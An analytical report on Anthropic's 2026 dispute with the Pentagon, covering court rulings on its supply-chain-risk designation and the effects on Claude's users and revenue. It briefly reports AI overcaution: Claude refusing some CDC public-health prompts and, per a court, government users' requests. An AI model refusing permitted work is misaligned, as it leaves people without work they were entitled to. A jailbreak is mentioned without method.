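Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at about the same time, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. According to Hickey, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an excluded supplier petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March. The same day, it sued in San Francisco to challenge the designation under an older law, section 3252, and Trump's and Hegseth's announcements.

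| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also "manipulating" a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
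| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |

Judge Lin's March injunction blocked one designation and restored the situation before Trump's order, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means. Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, which therefore stayed in force. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during an active conflict. The practical effect may have been milder than the rulings suggest. National Review's opinion piece *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* noted that the administration was reportedly letting government employees and contractors continue to use Claude.

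In August Judge Lin ruled that section 3252 covers covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and doesn't apply to a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The law required him to consider less intrusive measures, and the record didn't show that he had. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, violating the Fifth. Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

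The D.C. Circuit applied a law with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account on a little-known site, quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that, under the 2018 act, a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. It was enough that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves and might shape it so that the model refuses a task the military wants done.

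The different definitions explain only part of the split, because the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive and that the government had not shown it would have done the same without it. On the D.C. Circuit's account, Anthropic was designated for keeping its commitment, while on Judge Lin's account it was designated in large part for defending that commitment in public.

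Evidence supports both accounts. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February as the penalty for refusing the term, before Amodei's public refusal. This favors the D.C. Circuit's account, although Amodei had already published an essay on AI-enabled surveillance and weapons in January and given a newspaper interview on the subject. In favor of the other account, the same restrictions had stood for two years without any security complaint, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Most plausibly, the refusal was necessary for the designation and the publicity made it more likely, but the record does not show how much each contributed.

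Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. She read the 2018 act as covering deceptive and subversive conduct because "manipulate" appears in the statute alongside words such as "sabotage". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

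On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. The government was also expected to appeal the San Francisco judgment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

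### Is a supplier's veto an operational risk?

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that Anthropic's limits could interfere with an operation even if the company is not hostile. Michael stated in a sworn declaration that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, an officer in the middle of an attack might have to wait for the company's permission.

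The argument also has a democratic version, which is that voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, its senior fellow for AI, conceded that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that it cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

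In January, an Anthropic executive asked a military contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and nothing in the record shows that Anthropic tried to stop it. Still, military planners might reasonably dislike having to ask whether a supplier objects.

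How serious the risk is depends on what Anthropic could do during an operation. The Pentagon at first warned that the company might shut Claude down or change its behavior. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model once it is running on military systems. The government offered nothing to contradict this and later stopped relying on its original claim. The two restrictions on Claude Gov were only contractual, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A contract term can lead to a lawsuit after a mission or make a cautious commander hesitate before one, but it cannot stop the software during the mission.

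The government then made a better argument, about future models. The military cannot keep using an old version of Claude forever. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Anthropic trains each new version, which might refuse certain tasks in ways that testing does not reveal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

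Anthropic replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before approving it, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new one. Judge Lin added that many technology suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to. In her view, Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. Her point about other suppliers is right for sabotage, but a supplier that objects to certain uses is probably more likely than others to train a model that resists them, even if it does so openly. At oral argument in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Buyers have to rely more on a supplier's intentions when its model is harder to inspect.

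The argument is convincing as a reason to buy from someone else, but much less so as a reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude or to forbid a contractor from using it for its own accounts. The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, as Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, observed in May, but it used a rarely invoked security law instead. The D.C. Circuit majority answered that Claude also reached the department through its contractors. In its view, Hegseth was entitled to make a clean break because examining every use by every contractor would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

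### What the refusal cost

The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or roughly 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter. It is not entirely clear that Anthropic lost even that sum. According to a summary of the D.C. Circuit case, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers argued in San Francisco that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

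Anthropic probably gave up more than the ceiling amount. It had an early lead in classified systems and was negotiating to put Claude on a platform for the whole department. In June the Pentagon tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which stood to take over that work. Contracts for later models could have been worth far more than $100 million a year, but any figure would be a guess.

Anthropic's own estimates were much larger because they covered its other customers. The company stated in sworn evidence that the full set of government actions would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50–100%, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly ceiling of the original agreement. The government did not produce competing figures. Anthropic had a strong reason to describe the danger as large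 because it was asking a court for protection, but its executives would have risked penalties for knowingly giving false figures under oath.

More than 100 business customers had already contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. Many defense contractors looked into ending their reliance on Claude, and several law firms suggested that they reconsider the relationship. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. They also said that contractors who had used Claude to build products did not know whether they had to rebuild them.

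The injunction came less than four weeks after Trump's order, before the worst case could develop. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's later growth was a sign that the designation had done little harm. Judge Lin gave this argument little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the broadest measures. She was right that the growth cannot refute the estimate, which assumed those measures would stay in force. But no court suspended the narrower designation under the 2018 act, and Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% in the third quarter. This suggests that the company could withstand losing much of its military business, at least while demand elsewhere was growing so fast.

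The September ruling has revived the pressure on contractors. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The exclusion does not require that, but a contractor with a large Pentagon account and a small Claude subscription may decide that the subscription isn't worth the risk. Anthropic's third-quarter figures would barely include any resulting loss.

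These losses had different causes, and only some of them follow from the restriction itself.

| Loss | Most likely cause | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own Pentagon work | The restriction | The Pentagon required the all-lawful-purposes term and was free to choose another supplier |
| Work on Pentagon systems through contractors | Partly the restriction, partly the designation | The term was to cover contractors too, but the designation imposed a blanket exclusion |
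| Civilian agencies | Trump's order | Agencies cited the order when they stopped using Claude |
| Contractors' unrelated business | Hegseth's announcement | The government conceded that it had no legal basis |

If Anthropic had refused quietly, it would probably still have lost everything in the first row and some of the second. The government's lawyers argued that it would have lost more, because the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk even if Anthropic had made no public statement. Judge Lin was not persuaded, partly because private negotiations had stayed respectful and Anthropic had offered an orderly handover. If she is right, most of the "multiple billions" resulted from the quarrel, whereas the government's argument implies that any supplier that refuses the term should expect the designation, even if it refuses politely.

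The effect of politics is harder to separate out. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Amodei told his staff that the administration disliked the company for supporting AI regulation and for not supporting Trump. OpenAI stated limits on similar subjects and received a contract instead of a designation. Its weaker limits could explain the difference, but so could better relations with the administration. A comparison of two companies cannot show which mattered more. A politically friendly supplier that insisted on Anthropic's exact terms would make a more useful comparison, but no such supplier has come forward.

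### The June export controls

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Export controls restrict which foreign buyers can receive a technology, so they can reduce a company's sales even when the government buys nothing. Their connection to the Pentagon dispute is doubtful, because they came from a different department more than three months after the designation and had ended by September.

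Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told Axios, "We trust Anthropic," and said the company had done what the government asked. The next day Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Anthropic and the Pentagon had not settled their dispute over the two prohibited uses, so Anthropic had evidently satisfied Lutnick without giving in on them.

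The controls could still be connected to Anthropic's broader safety stance, because a company that publicly warns about the dangers of its own models gives regulators a reason to restrict them. Restrictions imposed for that reason would result from the company's candor and advocacy, and could fall on a company that had never refused a military contract. Personal relations may also have played a part. Curi reports that personality differences under Amodei's leadership had worsened the clash with the administration, and that Anthropic had given its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House. None of this establishes why Commerce acted, so the controls should not count as harm shown to result from the safety commitment.

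### Do other government buyers react the same way?

Civilian agencies are the clearest comparison because they had bought Claude under Anthropic's policies and had little use for autonomous weapons. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, announced an agreement to offer Claude to all three branches. Anthropic stated under oath that, apart from the negotiations over the two restrictions, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

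The agencies left because Trump told them to. The General Services Administration suspended Claude immediately, and the federal personnel office blocked it. The State Department told staff in a message to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS", meaning on the president's orders. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stopped using Claude within days. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency paused funded work that relied on it. Nothing in the agencies' messages suggests that they had found Claude's restrictions inconvenient. Losing one customer is much less likely to lead to losing others in this way when the customers are private companies with separate owners.

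In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and a safeguard caused it to refuse some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to make the model usable for public health work. The government later cited the episode in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but Judge Lin found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's handling of it. A health agency that needs answers about dangerous diseases can usually get a safeguard adjusted, because neither the agency nor the developer wants the refusals. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether the restricted uses were acceptable at all, so their dispute had no technical fix.

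A strong enough product could also bring government users back. In April, Anthropic offered government partners early access to Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it. The National Security Agency is part of the department that had called Anthropic a security risk. But Anthropic gave national security customers some of this help for free, so the agencies' use of Mythos is better evidence of demand for the model than of recovered revenue.

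Neither American law governs what allied governments buy, so they can decide for themselves, and the court records concern only American buyers. An ally whose forces share systems with the United States might still avoid Claude to stay compatible. Another might welcome a supplier that has shown it can refuse Washington, or worry that the same supplier could refuse it too. The Pentagon's response doesn't show which reaction is most common among other defense ministries.

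It may not even be typical of the Pentagon over time. The department accepted both restrictions for about two years, awarded Anthropic the July 2025 agreement while they were in force, and changed course only after adopting a new policy. Future leaders could change it again. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling strengthens the present policy, because officials can now threaten a reluctant supplier with exclusion from the whole defense supply chain. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, argues that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

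The threat also makes a rival's acceptance of the all-lawful-purposes term weaker evidence that it has no objection than it was before February 2026, because a company that accepts the term now may object strongly and be afraid to say so. Refusing has become riskier, so any future refusal would be a more credible sign of sincerity, and refusals will probably be rarer.

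## What app and subscription data show about consumers

The refusal almost certainly brought Claude a burst of new users at the end of February 2026. It is much harder to say how many stayed or paid, because Claude was already growing fast and Anthropic was advertising and launching products in the same weeks. Most figures come from firms that estimate use from samples of phones, web browsers or payment cards.

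### The first days

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, gives the most detailed figures for that weekend, comparing each day with the day before. US downloads of Claude rose 37% on Friday 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and another 51% on Saturday, to about twice Thursday's number. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% the same day, to nearly four times Friday's number.

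Claude's other measures rose less. The number of Americans who opened the app each day rose 12% on Friday, 5% on Saturday and 8% on Sunday, or 27% in all. Some people were also willing to pay, since subscription revenue inside the app rose 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, or 60% over the two days.

On Monday 2 March, Claude had 149,000 US downloads and ChatGPT had 124,000, according to Appfigures estimates reported in *Claude’s consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle*. Later that week, Anthropic said that more than a million people were signing up every day and that Claude was the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The sign-up figure is Anthropic's own. It is a worldwide count, as 9to5Google pointed out, and the new users may not be active or paying.

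### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

A percentage change in uninstalls does not show what share of users left. That depends on how many people uninstall the app on a normal day. Suppose a fraction u of ChatGPT's US users normally does so. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls averaged 200% above their level in the previous 30 days, so the extra loss over those four days was

4 × 2 × u = 8u.

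If ChatGPT loses 0.1% of its US users on an ordinary day, then it lost an extra 0.8% of them. For the extra loss to reach 10%, the ordinary daily loss would have to be 1.25%, which adds up to about 31% of users in a month. That seems implausible for an app that had 900 million weekly users worldwide in February, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026).

Lee's figures for daily use also suggest a small loss. ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% down on the previous week. Visits to its website were down 17%, but that figure compares a Sunday with a Monday, and people who use ChatGPT for work probably visit less on a Sunday.

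The 9% that often appears beside the 295% is the usual daily change in the number of ChatGPT uninstalls during the previous month. Lee calls it the average day-over-day uninstall rate, but if 9% of users had uninstalled the app each day, 94% would have gone within a month. Even the average change is a little misleading, because a number that rises by 50% one day and falls by a third the next is back where it started, yet its average daily change is about +8%. The 200% rise over four days is a better measure than either the 9% or the 295%.

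Large percentage rises can also come from small numbers. ChatGPT's one-star reviews rose 775% on Saturday, 100% on Sunday and 480% on Monday 2 March, when there were more than 5,000. That implies about 50 reviews on Friday, 430 on Saturday and 860 on Sunday, so the 775% rise was an increase of fewer than 400 reviews.

### Users and revenue through the rest of the year

Claude kept most of its spring growth, and its web traffic jumped again in October. Similarweb estimates that visits to claude.ai rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, then stayed between 947 million and 969 million a month from May to August, according to a summary of its report in Rijo (2026), *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*. In October, visits rose 23.8% to 1.25 billion, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Claude 10月网站访问量12.53亿次创历史新高，超过OpenAI ChatGPT和谷歌Gemini*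 (2026). The refusal could have started the spring rise, but it is unlikely to have caused a jump eight months later.

Some of these visitors are employees rather than consumers. Voronoi's *Anthropic Claude Corporate Logins Up Another 14% in October* (2026) notes that people also go through the site when they log in to company accounts. These logins are a tiny part of the traffic, but the same people may visit again during the day.

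Mobile revenue grew much faster than visits. *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (凤凰网, 2026) reports AppMagic's estimates that spending in Claude's app rose from $7.5 million in January to $97.2 million in July. ChatGPT's rose 28% to $312.2 million. In July, Claude's downloads fell 3.5% while its revenue rose 8.8%, so by then the growth came mostly from more users paying or users paying more. These figures exclude subscriptions bought on the web.

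Payment-card records show a smaller rise. The number of Americans paying for Claude and the amount they spent both grew about 75% between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The article uses the firm Indagari's analysis of card transactions by about 28 million US consumers. The AppMagic figures cover more countries and two more months, which accounts for some of the difference. Card records may also miss purchases billed through Apple or Google.

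| Measure | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly visits to Claude's website | 203 million (January) | 1.25 billion (October) |
| Monthly visits to ChatGPT's website | 5.4 billion (February) | 6.0 billion (October) |
| Claude's monthly phone revenue | $7.5 million (January) | $97.2 million (July) |
| ChatGPT's monthly phone revenue | about $244 million (January) | $312 million (July) |
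| ChatGPT's mobile audience as a multiple of Claude's | 60 (early March) | 14 (August) |

The last row combines Lee's figure with one from Moore (2026), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a report by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Both figures are based on Sensor Tower data. Similarweb's estimate for Claude is much higher, at 157 million monthly app users in August. If that were right and ChatGPT had 14 times as many, it would have 2.2 billion, more than twice the billion monthly users it reached in May. The trends in these estimates are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

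ChatGPT lost share but kept growing. It was still adding paying subscribers rapidly in March, according to Indagari data reported in TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026). In August it had three times as many US subscribers as Claude, which had overtaken Gemini earlier in the year. A study of seven AI assistants from 2023 to 2025, summarized by the University of Maryland's Smith School, found that major launches coincided with growth in the whole category, with little sign that the assistants took users from each other.

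Gemini gained far more web traffic than Claude did, although Google had not refused any Pentagon demands. Gemini's share of visits to AI chatbots rose from 6% to about 25% in the year to spring 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 77% to 57%, according to Similarweb figures in The Decoder. The article suggests that Google's promotion of Gemini on Android phones was the likely cause, so ChatGPT's falling share is poor evidence of a boycott.

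Consumers are also a minor part of Anthropic's business. About 40 million smaller customers, presumably including some small firms, provided 26% of its revenue in the year to September, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. Three months of phone revenue at July's level would be about $290 million, or 1.7% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. In June Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. That looks too harsh given Claude's later subscriber numbers, at least for paying users.

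### Did the new users stay?

Similarweb found that six-month retention of new claude.ai users had risen from 25% to 45%. This doesn't show whether the people who came to Claude in protest stayed, because nearly all the users behind the 45% figure joined before the boycott of ChatGPT began. Similarweb's data ended in August 2026, so the newest users it could follow for six months had joined in February, the month of the Super Bowl advertising. The refusal became public on 26 February, and most of the rush to Claude came in March.

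The retention figures for paying customers have a similar problem, since they may leave out everyone who subscribed because of the refusal. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card transactions by 174 million US consumers, 2.9% of whom were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. A year after first paying, about 45% of OpenAI's customers were still paying, compared with 33% of xAI's, 30% of Anthropic's and 25% of Google's, according to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). Netflix and Spotify keep nearly 70%. Anthropic's rate is low, but if the data ended in April 2026, everyone in the comparison had first paid by April 2025, before the refusal.

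One dataset does follow the same people through the dispute. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* tracked a panel of Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025 and checked their subscriptions again six months later. Of the 40,857 who had not also been paying for Claude, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who had been paying for both. Of those 2,439, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT.

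So people who already knew Claude were more likely to drop ChatGPT, and when they gave up one of the two, they usually gave up ChatGPT. The Pentagon deal may have driven them away, but improvements to Claude would explain the pattern equally well. People who pay for two services also have more reason to cancel one. The first figure makes a mass departure of ChatGPT's paying customers unlikely, although YipitData may have missed some cancellations.

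Even a weak preference can be enough to make consumers switch AI services. Egan and colleagues found that consumers care much less about which provider they use than about having AI at all. 凤凰网 reports the paper's estimate that a service would lose about 46% of its paying users if it raised its price by 10%. If demand were equally sensitive to larger changes, cutting the price of a $20 plan by $2.80 would double its subscribers. So if subscriptions double after a political dispute, the dispute may have mattered to customers only about as much as $2.80 a month. Anthropic could also lose those new subscribers to a slightly better or cheaper model.

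### What else changed at the same time

At least six things happened between January and March that could have brought users to Claude.

| What changed | When | What it could explain | What it leaves unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Bowl advertising | Early February | Sign-ups and downloads in the first half of February | The doubling of downloads on 27–28 February |
| Claude Code and Cowork | January onward | New subscribers, returning customers, better retention | Uninstalls of ChatGPT |
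| New models and features | All year | Later growth in revenue, perhaps the October jump | A jump within one weekend |
| A tool for importing memory from other chatbots | Around 1 March | Easier switching for people who had decided to leave ChatGPT | Why they decided to leave |
| Press attention | Late January onward | Downloads by people who had barely heard of Claude | Why ChatGPT's downloads fell |
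| Anger at OpenAI | 28 February onward | Uninstalls, one-star reviews, some of Claude's gain | Claude's growth before that date |

In its Super Bowl commercials, Anthropic mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT and promised that Claude would have none. Anthropic reported a significant increase in sign-ups after the game, according to Fast Company (2026). Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before the commercials and stayed in the top ten afterward, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Lee's figures put it outside the top 20 on 22 February, which would mean the effect had partly worn off before the refusal. But Claude had already climbed about 80 places before the commercials came out, from 124th on 28 January.

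The commercials may still have brought visitors to Claude's website, even though Similarweb found that only 0.46% of its web traffic came from paid advertising. That figure counts clicks on online ads, so someone who sees a television commercial and types in Claude's address counts as a direct visitor.

The products are a better explanation for the growth in payments. Claude Code is a programming tool, and Cowork, which came out in January, does office tasks. Anthropic told TechCrunch that a feature letting Claude operate a computer had also caused a surge in March. Free users could not use any of these. Indagari found that new subscriptions rose especially sharply between late January, when the press began to report the Pentagon feud, and Amodei's statement on 26 February. Most of that rise therefore came before anyone could be sure that Anthropic would refuse. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid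 subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* credits the launches, the marketing and the feud.

New models bring in customers too. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, the share of users who switch to it from a rival or resubscribe rises by about 25% that month (from 4% to 5%, for example), according to 凤凰网's account of the card study. A single release could hardly have doubled Claude's subscribers, but several in a row might add many.

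Press attention is the hardest of these to separate from the refusal, because most people learned of the refusal from the press. A second dispute allows a rough check on the effect of publicity. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over a disputed jailbreak, three days after Fable's launch. Visits to Claude's website hardly changed that summer, although The Next Web thought the clash had helped Claude with consumers. Publicity from a fight with the government was therefore probably not enough by itself to attract consumers. The comparison is imperfect because the shutdown also removed the models that new visitors might have come to try.

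Some of the anger at OpenAI had little to do with AI safety. Axios found people on social media who said they left because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated $25 million to a political group supporting Trump. Download figures don't distinguish these customers from those who switched because they supported Anthropic's limits on surveillance or weapons.

### Grok and the cost of lax safeguards

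If consumers reward safeguards, they should also leave a company whose safeguards fail. The clearest test is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI and built into the social network X. In January 2026, a scandal broke over people using Grok to sexualize photographs of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations, and xAI restricted the image tool.

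The usage figures do not show whether Grok lost customers over the scandal. Its website had 3.4% of chatbot visits in the spring, according to The Decoder, but a share at one date cannot show a fall. Rijo adds that Similarweb's count for Grok leaves out its use inside X, where the scandal took place. The count would therefore miss anyone who stopped using Grok there in disgust. xAI kept 33% of its paying customers over a year, a slightly higher share than Anthropic, but this does not show that they didn't mind the scandal. They had joined long before it, and at most the last few months of that year came after it.

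The blocks shut xAI out of two countries for a time, whatever its users there thought. Other consumer chatbot companies have also faced regulatory action or lawsuits over weak safeguards. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority stopped Replika, a companion chatbot, from using Italians' personal data, partly because it had no working age checks, and later fined its developer €5 million. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, faced lawsuits from families who blamed it for harm to their children, including a 14-year-old who died by suicide. The company barred minors from open-ended chats in late 2025 and agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his death.

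In each case the pressure came from a court or a regulator, and there is no good evidence that many users left first. Better safeguards could have let Character.AI keep the business of teenagers, whom it ended up excluding from its main product. Such cases support safeguards that protect the user, but they are much weaker support for a limit on military use, since a chatbot company is unlikely to face a consumer lawsuit for accepting a lawful defense contract.

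### How much of Claude's growth the refusal could explain

The best evidence that the dispute caused some of the growth is how suddenly downloads changed and which apps gained or lost them. On Friday, as the dispute came to a head, Claude's downloads rose 37% and ChatGPT's rose 14%. On Saturday, after OpenAI's deal, Claude's rose another 51% and ChatGPT's fell 13%. According to Lee, Gemini's rose only 9% over the same period. A product launch or a television commercial three weeks earlier would not produce that pattern.

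The data from the two days also suggest that the refusal was only part of the cause. Friday's news seems to have increased interest in chatbots generally, with Claude gaining most. The two apps moved in opposite directions only after OpenAI took the contract. If OpenAI had not taken it, Claude's gain might have been much smaller, and a company that refuses a contract cannot count on a rival doing something so unpopular the next day.

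The dispute accounts for a smaller share of Claude's growth over February as a whole. Claude's app had about 5 million daily users worldwide at the start of the month and 11.3 million on 2 March, according to Similarweb estimates in TechCrunch's *Claude's consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle*. Lee reports rises of 27% in the US from Friday to Sunday and 10% worldwide on Monday. If the US rise held worldwide, Claude had about 8 million daily users on the Thursday, so roughly half of the month's increase came before the weekend. Combining two firms' estimates is crude, but the result agrees with Indagari's finding that new subscriptions rose sharply before the refusal.

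Claude was already growing before this. A survey by PYMNTS (2026) found that its number of personal users grew 22% in January. Three more months at that rate would have added about 80% by April, but visits to Claude's website quadrupled. This suggests that growth sped up in the spring, although a survey of users and a count of visits are not quite comparable.

By a rough calculation, the protest could have directly supplied 5–9% of the 111 million people who visited Claude's website in August. Daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year by 2 March, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If a million a day was four times the January rate, about 750,000 of those sign-ups were extra. Over a four-week surge, that would make 21 million extra sign-ups. The calculation attributes all of them to the dispute, which is generous given the other causes. If between 25% and 45% of these people were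 still active in August, they would number 5 to 9 million.

Claude's better products seem a more likely reason than the refusal for most of the year's growth in consumer revenue, though these data cannot rule out that the dispute made more people willing to try them. The refusal could have had a larger indirect effect if people who joined after it recommended Claude to friends or brought it to work. But visits should then have kept growing through the summer, and they were flat from May.

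The most useful missing figure is the retention rate of people who joined in the first week of March, compared with that of people who joined in mid-February. Both groups found much the same product, so a large difference would suggest that they came for different reasons. The March group reached six months in September, too late for Similarweb's report, but Anthropic must already know how many of them stayed and how many pay.

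## What business customers did

Businesses bring Anthropic far more revenue than consumers and the military combined. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that serves investors, put them at 80% of revenue in June, and InterCapital, an investment firm, put them at about 85%. At third-quarter sales, a 1% change in business customers' spending is about $140 million a quarter, while the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. So a change in spending too small to notice in any one account could outweigh the loss of the military contract.

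### Revenue before and after the refusal

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter of the refusal and again in the next. Most figures below come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026. The figure for late 2025 is the full-year total minus the total for the first nine months.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
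| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | about 45% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Much of Anthropic's growth in the first quarter of 2026 came before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, nearly two-thirds of the way through the quarter, so the refusal cannot explain it. InterCapital puts Anthropic's run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion early in the second quarter and $47 billion in late May. Anthropic reported a run rate of $14 billion when it announced a funding round in February, before the refusal.

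If the February figure is from mid-month and the $30 billion figure is from early April, revenue grew by roughly 35% a month before mid-February, 55% a month from then until early April, and 31% a month through late May. Growth sped up around the time of the refusal. If it had stayed at 35%, the annual run rate in early April would have been about $24 billion instead of $30 billion, so the dispute could have added at most about $6 billion by then, and only if nothing else sped growth up.

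The true figure is probably much smaller, because customers who already used Claude supplied most of the growth. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Nine times the $1.4 billion in revenue from the third quarter of 2025 is $12.6 billion, or about three-quarters of revenue in the same quarter of 2026. This estimate is rough because companies differ in which customers they include when they calculate retention. These firms chose Claude before any dispute became public. Approval of Anthropic's stand might have stopped some of them from leaving, but it would hardly make them spend nine times as much.

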